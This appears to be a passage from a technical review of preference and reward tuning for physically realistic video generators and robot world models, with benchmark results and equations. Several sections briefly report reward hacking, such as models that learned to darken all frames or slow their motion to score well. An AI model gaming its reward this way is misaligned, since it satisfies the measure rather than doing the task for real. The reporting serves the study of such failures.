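Cai and colleagues go further and use the untouched recording as the winner. They first had a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images or video) check a million captioned videos for objects, materials and forces, and kept about 135,000 that showed enough physical interaction. A second automated judge, VideoCon-Physics, rated different kinds of action. They then selected 17,000 clips, favouring the kinds of action with low ratings, so that an action rated 0.2 got about six times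 the weight of one rated 0.8. Finally, they used the open generator Wan2.1 to produce rival clips for each caption from different random seeds.

PhyGDPO compares the real clip $x^w$ with a group of $m$ generated ones, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options:

$$P(\text{real clip wins})=\frac{e^{r(x^w)}}{e^{r(x^w)}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{r(x^{l_j})}}$$

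If a real clip faces three generated ones and all four have equal scores, it wins a quarter of the time. As in ordinary DPO, the generator's change in log-probability takes the place of the reward $r$. Processing whole groups would be slow, so Cai and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss that needs only one generated clip at a time. With the constants gathered into $c$, each training step reduces

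$$-\gamma_j\log\sigma\!\Big(-\alpha_j c\,\big[(\ell^{w}_{\theta}-\ell^{w}_{\mathrm{ref}})-(\ell^{l_j}_{\theta}-\ell^{l_j}_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the flow-matching error on a clip, either for the model in training ($\theta$) or for the reference model. Training can lower this loss by reducing the error on the real clip, as pretraining does, or by increasing the error on the generated clip, which pretraining never does. The weights $\alpha_j$ and $\gamma_j$ are larger when VideoCon-Physics gives the generated clip a worse rating. With the published settings, the worst-rated clip has about 2.2 times as much influence on the model's updates as the best-rated one at the start of training. VideoCon-Physics therefore affects how much each pair counts, but not which clip in the pair is preferred.

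On VideoPhy-2, where an automated judge checks both physics and agreement with the prompt, the pass rate of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 rose from 12.9% to 16.3% after tuning. On the hardest 180 prompts, passes rose from two to nine. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the overall pass rate rose from 41% to 55%, so the percentages depend on the judge, but the direction was the same. Cai and colleagues also asked 104 people which of two clips followed the laws of physics better, and they picked the tuned model over the untuned one 86.5% of the time.

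### Why a recording is a better winner than a favourite

Comparisons between recordings and generated clips have a property that comparisons of taste lack: they can correct frequencies. Suppose the winner is always a random recording and the loser a random clip from the reference model, for the same scene and action. The reward that best explains who wins is then the log of how much more common a clip is in reality than in the model. Putting that reward into the exponential tilt gives

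$$r(x)=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\text{constant},\qquad p^*(x)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$ the tuned model matches the real distribution. Suppose the generator predicts that the fast grip holds 75% of the time, when it actually holds 60% of the time. Drops then appear more often among the winners than among the losers, and tuning lowers the prediction to 60%. A weaker tilt at $\beta=2$ lowers it only to 68%, and a stronger one at $\beta=0.5$ overshoots to 43%. The result therefore depends on $\beta$, but the model can learn how often mugs are dropped without anyone preferring drops.

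This is probably the best reason to think that the problem comes from the comparison rather than from preference tuning itself. But it depends on conditions that existing methods don't fully meet. The recordings have to be unselected, and PhyGDPO selects them for physical interest. The reward also reflects any other difference between recordings and generated clips, including camera noise and texture. RDPO reduces this second problem by regenerating the real clip, but the resulting target lies between the model and reality.

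### Finer comparisons, simulated drops and a physics score

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Fine-grained Preference Optimization for Physically Plausible Video Generation*, worry that a single verdict on two whole clips says too little about what went wrong. Their method, PhysHPO, makes comparisons at four levels, always with a real clip as the winner:

- For the overall content, the real clip competes with two generated ones. One is the most similar of three attempts at the same prompt, and the other comes from a prompt with words masked out.
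- For the physical state, it competes with a copy of itself whose first and last two frames have been swapped for others.
- For motion, the comparison uses structural information such as optical flow (the movement of each point between frames) in place of ordinary images.
- For meaning, the same real clip appears with its own caption and with one altered to fit the generated clip, and the model learns to prefer the true caption.

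The overall level alone raised the generator CogVideoX-5B's score on the VideoPhy benchmark from 39.6 to 41.9. Adding the state comparison raised it to 43.6, motion to 45.1 and meaning to 45.9. With ordinary DPO, training on 21,000 clips chosen for realism, visible physics and variety worked better than training on the full collection of 433,000.

*PHYSMASTER* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks some of its pairs of generated clips against a known outcome. The team simulated objects falling from rest onto other objects. Gravity and the starting frame determine the path, so a program can select the generated clip closer to the simulation. The generator also receives features from a separate encoder, which extracts clues such as material and position from the first frame. Training begins with ordinary fine-tuning of the generator and encoder, then applies DPO to the generator, and finally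 to only the last part of the encoder.

The average distance between the object's generated and true positions fell from 0.107 to 0.053 with fine-tuning, and then to 0.047 with the two rounds of DPO. Preferences helped, but most of the improvement came from imitating correct examples. Everyday scenes have no simulated answer to compare against, so Ji and colleagues used human labels instead, and 500 labelled samples were enough for a clear gain.

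PhysCorr comes closest to conventional preference tuning. Wang and colleagues collected human scores for physical plausibility on ten videos for each of 300 prompts, and trained a reward model to reproduce those scores. One part of the reward model's score measures how similar consecutive frames are. The other comes from a small vision-language model that answers two physics questions about the clip, the second harder than the first. The generator makes four clips per prompt, and DPO trains it to favor the best-scoring clip over the worst-scoring one, giving more weight to pairs with unusual scores. The frame-similarity part has a weakness, since a frozen video would get full marks.

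The table compares the five methods, along with ordinary fine-tuning on real clips where the papers report a figure for it. The scales differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Base model | Benchmark | Untuned | Fine-tuned only | With preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDPO (Qian and colleagues) | LTX-Video 2B | Physics-IQ | 24.4 | 24.6 | 25.7 |
| PhyGDPO (Cai and colleagues) | Wan2.1 1.3B | VideoPhy-2 | 12.3% | 12.8% | 14.1% |
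| PhysMaster (Ji and colleagues) | Own image-to-video model | VideoPhy, physics only | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| PhysHPO (Chen, Huang and colleagues) | CogVideoX-5B | VideoPhy | 39.6 | – | 45.9 |
| PhysCorr (Wang and colleagues) | Wan2.1 14B | VBench-2.0, mechanics | 60.9 | – | 62.6 |

In all three rows with a fine-tuning figure, preferences added more than fine-tuning did. This supports the claim that models learn something from rejected clips that they do not learn from good examples alone. The choice of comparison also matters. On the same clips and the same 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1, two general-purpose versions of DPO reached only 12.8% and 13.1% on VideoPhy-2, and on PhysHPO's data ordinary DPO reached 41.3. None of the gains makes a generator reliable, though, since a model that passes 14% of a physics test still fails most of it.

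### Rewards that do not come from human taste

If the fault lies in what developers reward, they can also drop human judgment and ask a different kind of model. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, use V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learned from video to predict compact features of missing parts instead of their pixels. Their reward, WMReward, measures how well V-JEPA 2 predicts a generated clip from its own earlier frames:

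$$r(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K}\big(1-\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)\big)$$

At each position $k$ of a sliding window, V-JEPA 2 predicts the features $\hat z_k$ of the next few frames, and $z_k$ holds the features of the frames the generator made. If a ball vanishes in mid-air, $\hat z_k$ and $z_k$ differ, which lowers the reward.

Yuan and colleagues apply the reward without changing the generator's weights. They generate several clips and keep the one with the highest reward, use the reward's gradient to steer each denoising step, or combine the two. When MAGI-1 continued three seconds of real video, selecting from 16 candidates raised its Physics-IQ score from 55.2 to 60.3, and adding steering raised it to 62.0. Steering alone had no effect. Selection also raised Sora 2's score from 42.3 to 46.4 when it started from a single image. Using vision-language models to pick the clip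 mostly made little difference or lowered the score. Generating and steering 16 MAGI-1 clips takes about 79 times as much computation as generating one clip normally.

Low surprise does not guarantee correct physics, because a clip in which nothing happens is easy to predict. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that WMReward could prefer such clips. In one example, the prompt described a statue rotating on its base, and WMReward chose a clip in which the statue hardly moved.

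Their remedy, SPAR, gives each clip its own baseline. It freezes the clip's first and middle frames into two static videos, measures V-JEPA 2's prediction error on those, and subtracts the error on the moving clip. Suppose a nearly still clip has an error of 0.10, against 0.08 for its frozen frames, and a livelier clip has an error of 0.14, against 0.15 for its frozen frames. WMReward would choose the nearly still clip for its lower error, but SPAR would choose the livelier one because it scores 0.01, against −0.02 for the still clip. The full version also gives more weight to the parts of the image with the largest errors and less to brief spikes in error.

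Zhang and colleagues tested this on the generator MiniMax-H3, with three candidates per prompt. On a corrected version of Physics-IQ, random choice scored 40.6, WMReward 42.9 and SPAR 44.5. On PhyGenBench, which tests a range of physical phenomena, WMReward did no better than random choice (61.9 against 62.1), while SPAR reached 65.0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that selection can't fix an error that all the candidates share.

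For a robot, choosing the highest-scoring clip can also make failures look rarer than they are, which SPAR's baseline doesn't necessarily prevent. Suppose V-JEPA 2 predicts that the mug will stay in the gripper, so every hold scores higher than every drop. With the fast grip, the best of three clips would show a drop only when all three do, about 6% of the time instead of 40%, and the best of 16 would almost never show one. Yuan and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 has limited ability to model weight and friction, which determine whether a mug slips.

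Another approach is to measure the motion directly. *PHYMOTION* (2026) describes a reward for videos of people. Software reconstructs the person's body in three dimensions and transfers its movement to a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three scores cover the body's own movement (joints bending too far or too fast, limbs passing through each other), its contact with the ground (sliding, floating or unbalanced feet), and the forces the movement would require. Reinforcement learning uses the average of the three as the reward, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

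In its most useful experiment, *PHYMOTION* trained the same generator, Causal Forcing, under the same setup, once with the body-based reward and once with the motion-quality score from VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences. On VideoPhy's five-point physics scale, the generator's score rose from 4.06 to 4.12 with VideoAlign and to 4.29 with the body-based reward. This fits the claim that the choice of reward matters more than whether reward tuning is used at all.

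Rewards based on physical measurements can still miss important errors. The PISA experiments (2025) tuned a generator on falling objects with rewards based on depth and optical flow. In Ji and colleagues' comparison on real falling objects, PISA's objects followed the true path about as closely as PhysMaster's but kept their shape less well, because PISA's rewards targeted the path and did not prevent deformation.

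### Did the videos look worse?

Tuning for physics has generally not made videos less attractive, which suggests that physical accuracy and visual appeal don't conflict strongly. On VBench, a set of automated measures of video quality, PhysHPO raised CogVideoX-5B's total from 81.9 to 82.8, and RDPO slightly raised LTX-Video's scores for aesthetics and image quality. PhysCorr's effects on appearance were small and mixed. WMReward changed image and aesthetic quality very little, with more small gains than losses, and people more often preferred the look of the clips it chose. Physical errors such as a limb passing through a table also look bad, so removing them probably improves both physics and appearance.

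With WMReward, the share of MAGI-1's text-to-video clips that passed VideoPhy's physics check rose from 25% to 33%, but the share that matched the prompt fell from 54% to 45%. WMReward scores clips with V-JEPA 2, which does not receive the prompt, so a clip can score well by showing something easier than what the user asked for. Human raters found little change in how well clips matched the prompt, so the automated check may overstate the drop.

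PhyMotion's main drawback was that it reduced movement. On Causal Forcing, every outside measure improved except dynamic degree, which fell from 0.63 to 0.41. On a second generator, FastWan, dynamic degree fell from 0.93 to 0.42, and the score for human anatomy fell slightly. People still ranked the tuned Causal Forcing first overall, ahead of a Wan2.2 model with about ten times as many parameters. Some of the lost movement may have been flicker and other faults, and the share of clips that showed the whole requested action rose from 14% to 22%. But raters also judged 8% of the clips too slow, up from 3%. The reward penalizes fast joints, large forces and high effort, and slower movement easily reduces all three, so a physical reward leaves room for reward hacking just as one based on human judgments does.

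### Short clips, no agent and no actions

A sceptic could accept these gains and still doubt that they matter for training a robot. The experiments use clips a few seconds long, and automated judges of plausibility do most of the scoring. No policy learns from the videos, and the model receives no gripper commands. How well people and automated judges notice physical errors is a separate question, but even a perfect judge of single clips would not notice that drops are missing across the whole set.

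The objection is weaker against the Physics-IQ and PhysMaster results, which test something closer to physical fidelity than to plausibility. Physics-IQ compares a clip with a recording of the same event, and PhysMaster's simulated drops have one correct path. But because a drop from rest has only one outcome, learning to predict it doesn't show that a model can give two possible outcomes their right frequencies, and none of these papers reports a test of that.

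The use of captions is a more awkward difference. One test prompt from Cai and colleagues is "A person shovels snow from a garden path, leaving a clear path." The prompt states the result, and a good text-to-video model should show it. A robot's world model receives only the movement of the shovel and has to predict whether the path ends up clear. After tuning, PhysHPO's generator was also better at following impossible prompts, such as a car driving through the ocean as if it were flying. That is useful for making films, but a world model should show the car sinking.

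These problems are not inherent in comparisons. Robotics groups already record their robots' actions and the video that follows. They could use the recorded video as the preferred clip and the model's predictions from the same starting image and commands as the rejected ones. Such pairs would penalize clips that don't follow the commands as well as clips that violate the laws of physics. If the recordings included failures at their natural rate, the pairs would also push the predicted drop rate towards the real one. However, they would have little to do with anyone's taste, and the case for preferences is strongest when the preferred clip is a record of what happened.

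## The case that the consequences of actions matter most

Training on recordings corrects a world model wherever its output differs from the recording, in the grain of a table as much as in the fall of a mug. A robot choosing between two grips needs to know how their results would differ, and it can ignore nearly everything else. On the third view, tuning for visual appeal and tuning for general physical plausibility both aim at the wrong target, because a clip can be beautiful and obey every physical law without showing what a particular command would cause.

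### Accurate models that control badly

The argument is older than generative video. In model-based reinforcement learning, developers first train a model to predict the next state and then use it to choose actions. The two steps maximize different quantities:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a_{t:t+T}}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

The first sum gives every recorded transition the same weight and contains no reward. The second depends on the model only in the situations that the agent's plans pass through. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch and measured it on two simulated tasks. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running figure called the half cheetah, then compared each model's likelihood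 with the reward its controller earned. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

Lambert and colleagues also started from a good pole-balancing model, whose controller earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. But it does show that two models can score about equally well on the usual training loss and yield very different rewards. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes predictive accuracy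 as often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen.

### What a model has to get right

If likelihood is the wrong standard, a better one has to say which errors matter. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise answer. Let $v$ be a function that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ works out how good a state is if the agent acts once and then collects the value of wherever it ends up:

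$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\;s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

A learned model has its own version of this update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and probabilities in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v=\mathcal{T}_\pi v\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

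Such a model may move probability freely between futures of equal value.

The two grips show how much freedom this leaves. As before, the fast grip holds the mug 60% of the time, and the slow grip holds it 95% of the time but carries a penalty of 0.2. Suppose a held mug can hang from its handle or its rim. For a robot that only has to lift the mug, either way of hanging is worth 1 and a drop is worth 0.

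One hypothetical world model draws the mug as a grey smudge and shows every held mug hanging from its handle, which is often wrong, but in its predictions the mug falls exactly as often as the real one does. Another shows a crisp, physically flawless lift 90% of the time, regardless of the grip the robot commands.

| Source of prediction | Fast grip holds | Slow grip holds | Value of fast | Value of slow | Robot picks | True value of that choice |
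|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 60% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Slow | 0.75 |
| Ugly model | 60% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Slow | 0.75 |
| Beautiful model | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.70 | Fast | 0.60 |

The ugly model is value equivalent for this task and these two grips, which is more than the decision requires. If a model predicted 40% and 75%, both values would be wrong by 0.20, but an agent using it would still pick the slow grip.

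Focusing on the consequences of actions matters in practice because a model's capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may fail to be value equivalent even when the same class of models contains one that is. A small network can use so much of its capacity on wood grain that it has too little left to model how mugs slip. Grimm and colleagues also argue that the principle of value equivalence explains the success of several earlier systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans with a learned model without having to reconstruct the board.

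### Eight levels of evidence

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think the field has forgotten this lesson. Their position paper, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, sorts the evidence for a world model into eight levels, from how its video looks to how it affects decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the video look real? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
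| 1 | Does it match a held-out recording? | Pixel and perceptual error |
| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Automated judges, caption scores |
| 3 | Does it obey everyday physics? | Physics questions, checks on contact and depth |
| 4 | Does changing the action change the result correctly? | Different actions from the same starting point |
| 5 | Does it predict success and reward? | Accuracy and calibration of predicted success |
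| 6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
| 7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Real gains after planning or training |

Tuning for appeal targets level 0, and the methods that teach physics through preferences mostly report gains at level 3. The beautiful model above would pass both levels but fail level 4, which Yu and colleagues treat as the threshold for a world model meant for decisions. A video predictor estimates what usually comes next, but an agent needs a prediction of what would follow from an action it chooses. Operators tend to close a gripper only when it is well placed, so their recordings rarely show what happens when it closes too early, as it might under a learned policy.

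Proponents of this view mainly object that papers support strong claims with weak evidence. For example, developers cite video-quality benchmarks, which are appropriate for video generators, as evidence for simulators meant to train robots. Among roughly forty papers on using world models for robot learning or evaluation, the most common evidence was a match with recordings (level 1) and the final success of a policy (level 7). A policy's success doesn't isolate the quality of the world model, because it also depends on the reward model, the training algorithm and the choice of data. Only about a dozen of the papers tested whether the model ranked policies correctly.

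Almost none reported what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap:

$$\text{XGap}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is a policy optimized inside the world model, $\hat J$ is its predicted return and $J$ is its real return. For the robot that relied on the visually appealing model, the gap is $0.90-0.60=0.30$. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller had a gap of 1,893 steps, so researchers have known how to measure this since 2018. The paper counts come from Yu and colleagues' summary tables rather than a full audit, but miscounting a few papers would hardly change the conclusion.

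One proposal is that developers should first declare the tasks, policies, time horizon and use that a model is meant for. Visual quality should never make up for failure at the higher levels. In an illustrative scoring scheme for tabletop robots, a model scores zero unless it orders the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time, ranks pairs of policies correctly at least 75% of the time, and gives reasonably calibrated predictions of success.

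Yu and colleagues concede that "judge decision models by decisions" is close to a truism. Their more substantive claim is that visual scores can be misleading, and they cite two benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, in which better-looking video was not reliably more useful.

### Reading the action back from the video

The view also suggests a different kind of reward. If a generated video really follows a command, an observer should be able to work out the command from the video. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, use an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action that led from one frame to the next. Their method, RLIR, rewards a clip of $n$ frames with the share of actions that this network recovers correctly:

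$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

GRPO then tunes the world model on this reward. Ye and colleagues applied this method to two kinds of Minecraft world model, MineWorld and NFD, using an inverse dynamics model trained on 2,000 hours of play. About 1,000 training samples were enough for the GRPO tuning.

RLIR improved the models' response to actions more than other rewards did. For the 700-million-parameter MineWorld, it raised the F1 score for recovered actions (which accounts for both missed and wrongly detected actions and has a maximum of 1) from 0.70 to 0.81. Real game footage scores 0.87. The human-preference model VideoAlign raised MineWorld's score only to 0.73, and a reward for matching the recorded pixels raised it to 0.71. On NFD, RLIR raised the score from 0.77 to 0.83, while VideoAlign left it at 0.76. VideoAlign did improve the look of both models' videos,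 bringing them closer to real footage overall, but it did little for the controls. The pixel reward also led to reward hacking, as much of the training footage was dark and the models learned to darken everything.

An inverse dynamics model produced both the F1 scores and RLIR's reward, which gives RLIR an advantage on F1. But RLIR's clips also became more similar to the recorded frames, so the gain was probably real.

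For a robot, this reward can fail to penalize errors in how objects respond. In Minecraft, the inverse dynamics model infers actions partly from their effects, such as cracks appearing in a tree trunk under attack. But a robot's gripper can be seen closing whatever the mug does, so a clip in which the mug stays stuck to an open hand might score lower for the hand's position but never for the mug's behavior. The exponential tilt applies here too, so if falling objects made commands harder to infer from the clip, tuning would make drops rarer.

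### Asking judges about actions

Preference judgments can take consequences into account, since people who know the command can compare how well two clips carry it out. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies this idea in a reward model for world models in which a user moves a camera through a scene. The reward model splits a pair of videos into chunks of four actions and uses frames from the start, middle and end of each action. For each chunk, it picks a winner for following the actions and, separately, a winner for visual quality. These picks are counted as votes to decide the overall winner on each criterion. A video that follows a command to move the camera forward, for example, should show objects in view growing larger.

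In a test on 760 pairs of videos that people had compared, with ties allowed, WorldReward matched the human verdict on actions for 77.6% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5.5 and 70.5% for a geometric method that reconstructs the camera's path. VideoAlign, which doesn't judge actions, matched the human verdict on motion quality for only 40.1% of pairs, against 73.0% for WorldReward. Using WorldReward as a reward for the world model HY-WorldPlay 1.5 improved both the model's response to commands and its visual quality. WorldReward's verdicts on these two enter training as separate rewards with an adjustable balance, so developers can see when they are trading one for the other. But moving a camera has a nearly certain result, so these findings are weak evidence about actions with uncertain results, such as gripping a mug that may slip.

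In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tune a world model for robot tasks using a judge, a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on 10,000 annotated videos. The judge gives up to 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for successful manipulation, 2 for physics, and 1 each for consistency between action and outcome, consistency over time, and realistic contact. Running the judge during training would be slow, so a much smaller network learns to imitate its scores, and the judge regularly rescores fresh videos to keep the imitation accurate. The tuned world model scored 8.52 out of 10, compared with 7.74 for the best competitor.

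The rubric suits a video generator better than a simulator, even though it sounds like a list of consequences. Five of the ten points are for following the instruction and succeeding. The reward model is given the instruction and the video but not the robot's commands, so it can't be used to check whether a particular movement should have failed. A correct prediction of a failed grasp loses points, so this reward could in principle strengthen success bias. Wu and colleagues measured the 10.1% gain with their own judge, although a second automated judge and a small human study supported the ranking. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that policies improve.

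### Tuning on commands that should fail

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with failure directly. They build their world model, HF-WM, from a small Cosmos 3 model, training it first on about 45,000 robot recordings and 83,000 recordings of people handling objects, and then with GRPO. In about half of the training clips, they alter the recorded commands, for instance by reopening the gripper mid-lift or shifting the path of the hand. No camera recorded what those altered commands would have done, so they use two rewards instead of a recording.

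A network computes the action reward by scoring how well the generated frames match a drawing of the commanded arm laid over them. For the plausibility reward, the vision-language model Gemini 3.7 Flash writes eight yes-or-no questions about the scene before it receives any generated clips, then answers them for each of four candidate clips. Three questions cover serious faults, such as an object floating without support. A clip that fails any of these three gets no action reward, so following the commands can't make up for impossible physics. A dropped mug doesn't count as a fault if the clip shows it losing its support.

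Tu and colleagues also gave every robot clip the same neutral caption, because they had found that descriptive text biased the video towards what the words described and away from what the commands would cause.

They then tuned the model with each reward alone and with both, and tested it on 200 real attempts, half of them failures. In the table, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and latent error compare a generated clip with the recording of the same attempt. FVD compares the set of generated videos with a set of real ones, and FID does the same for single frames. Action error is the difference between the commands and the actions that an inverse dynamics model recovers.

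| Rewards | PSNR ↑ | SSIM ↑ | LPIPS ↓ | FVD ↓ | FID ↓ | Latent error ↓ | Action error ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.83 | 0.887 | 0.086 | 14.99 | 15.99 | 0.198 | 0.355 |
| Action only | 25.83 | 0.887 | 0.086 | 14.96 | 15.96 | 0.198 | 0.348 |
| Plausibility only | 25.57 | 0.862 | 0.098 | 15.31 | 15.45 | 0.209 | 0.381 |
| Both | 26.08 | 0.889 | 0.082 | 14.45 | 14.29 | 0.193 | 0.332 |

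With the plausibility reward alone, the model tended to generate scenes that were almost still, or believable motion that contradicted the commands. Either will satisfy a judge who considers only whether a clip is possible. Action error was higher than before tuning, meaning the movement followed the commands less closely. The only score in the table that improved was FID, which measures how realistic single frames look.

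With the action reward alone, the arm moved as commanded, but backgrounds became unstable and objects reacted implausibly to the arm. Most of the scores stayed the same, so these faults are visible mainly in the clips.

Splitting the results by outcome shows where the combined rewards helped. This breakdown also includes a fifth version, which used both rewards but only the original commands.

| Rewards | Action error, successes | Action error, failures | FVD, successes | FVD, failures |
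|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.334 | 0.376 | 13.69 | 16.30 |
| Action only | 0.330 | 0.365 | 13.55 | 16.37 |
| Plausibility only | 0.363 | 0.398 | 14.67 | 15.94 |
| Both, original commands | 0.328 | 0.374 | 13.38 | 16.14 |
| Both, with altered commands | 0.328 | 0.336 | 13.35 | 15.55 |

Altering the commands made almost no difference on successful attempts, but on failed ones it accounted for nearly all of the improvement in action error, which fell from 0.374 to 0.336. The choice of situations therefore mattered as much as the choice of reward. In one example, the model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper opened before tuning, and falling afterward.

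The rewards had a modest overall effect. The first stage of training had already cut the action error from 1.108 to 0.355. Neither reward teaches the model how often a mug should slip. When a hold and a slip score equally well, the model's ratio of holds to slips still comes from recordings of mostly successful attempts.

HF-WM did well on a test closer to level 6. Tu and colleagues gave it the starting image and the actions from 90 real sessions for each of six policies, and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.98 with them. The actions were fixed in advance, so the policies never reacted to generated frames. The test also covered only the finished model, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed. In a simulator, using HF-WM to choose among four candidate actions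 raised a policy's success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%.

### Which tasks, and what the policy can see

The ugly model was good enough for lifting, but suppose the next job is pouring, for which the robot has to hold the mug by its handle. In reality, the fast grip leaves the robot holding the handle 40% of the time, and the slow grip only 10% of the time. The ugly model shows every held mug hanging from its handle, so it predicts 60% for the fast grip and 95% for the slow one. The robot therefore picks the slow grip, even though its actual value after the time penalty is −0.10, compared with 0.40 for the fast grip.

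Adding pouring to the set of value functions rules out the ugly model and, in this small example, every other wrong model. Matching the value of lifting fixes the probability of a drop, matching the value of pouring fixes the probability of a handle hold, and the remaining probability must be that of a rim hold. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and value functions grows, the set of value-equivalent models shrinks until only a perfect model of the world remains.

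A company that releases a world model for other people's robots doesn't know whether the robots will lift mugs, pour from them or wash them, so broad physical fidelity is a sensible goal. The thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that objective mismatch is often tolerable for a single task, but fixing it becomes critical when the environment changes.

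Too narrow a focus can hurt performance even on one task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near the best known path for balancing the pole. This helped when data were scarce, but control got worse when the data lay too close to that path, because the controller sometimes strayed to where the model was unreliable. The method also requires developers to know a good solution in advance.

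The ugly model also works only for an agent that can recognise a grey smudge as a mug. Most current robot policies take camera images as input. If the policy doesn't recognise the generated mug, it will choose different actions, and what it learns may not carry over to a real camera. The reward often depends on pixels too. *WorldGym* (2025), which uses a world model to evaluate policies, has GPT-4o judge from the generated frames whether a task succeeded, so a blurred frame can cause a success to be scored as a failure. V-JEPA 2 and similar models avoid part of this problem because a planner can work directly on the features they predict.

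So image realism matters to the consequences, but viewers reward a different kind of realism from the one the policy needs. The policy needs frames like those its own camera will produce, including ones with motion blur, poor framing and bad light, and tuning for appeal tends to remove these flaws.

The purest form of this view would tune a world model on the real performance of agents that rely on it. The main obstacle is probably the number of real trials required. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 75%, then with 50 real trials of each, the worse policy would still do at least as well as the better one about 6% of the time. That single comparison takes 100 robot trials, and reinforcement learning on a video generator needs thousands of comparisons. Inverse dynamics models and plausibility checklists are more practical substitutes, but like any substitute, they can drift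 from what they are meant to measure, which here is the agents' real performance.

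## What reward tuning has done to motion and physics in practice

Several teams have published measurements that bear on whether a human-preference reward changes a generator's motion and physics. Cosmos-Predict2.5 is especially relevant because NVIDIA built it for robots and vehicles and then tuned it with VideoAlign, a reward model fitted to human comparisons of videos.

### A robot model tuned with VideoAlign

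*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes NVIDIA's procedure. NVIDIA first fine-tuned separate copies of the pretrained model on different kinds of video, including driving, robotic manipulation and fast motion, and then merged the copies into one model. The team made more than 20 merged versions, picked promising ones by looking at a few difficult examples, and checked those with human votes, so people's preferences influenced the model before any reward model did.

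Reinforcement learning was the last stage of training. For 256 steps, the two-billion-parameter version generated eight videos for each prompt, VideoAlign scored them, and GRPO updated the model from those scores. To limit reward hacking, NVIDIA also kept training the model on real clips from the fine-tuning data with the ordinary denoising loss.

The table gives VideoAlign's scores for the merged model before and after reinforcement learning.

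| Video starts from | Stage | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Before | 1.69 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 1.23 |
| Text | After | 1.75 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 1.74 |
| Image | Before | 1.57 | −0.82 | −0.52 | 0.24 |
| Image | After | 1.57 | −0.68 | −0.44 | 0.45 |

People also preferred the tuned model's videos on average in both settings. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training method, gives figures for a similar run of 128 steps. The tuned model's share of the votes was 22.9 percentage points higher than the untuned model's when videos started from text, but only 4.2 points higher when they started from an image. A robot's world model always starts from an image, which already fixes the lighting and framing, so tuning for appeal may have less to change.

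NVIDIA does not report whether this step made the videos match real events more or less closely. It does compare the pretrained and finished models on PAI-Bench, where an automated judge answers questions about videos in seven areas, including physics and robotics. The score rose from 0.782 to 0.804 for videos made from text and from 0.824 to 0.840 for those made from an image, but these gains also include the effects of fine-tuning and merging. Outsiders can't easily separate the steps, because NVIDIA's list of released models includes the pretrained and finished versions but not the merged one.

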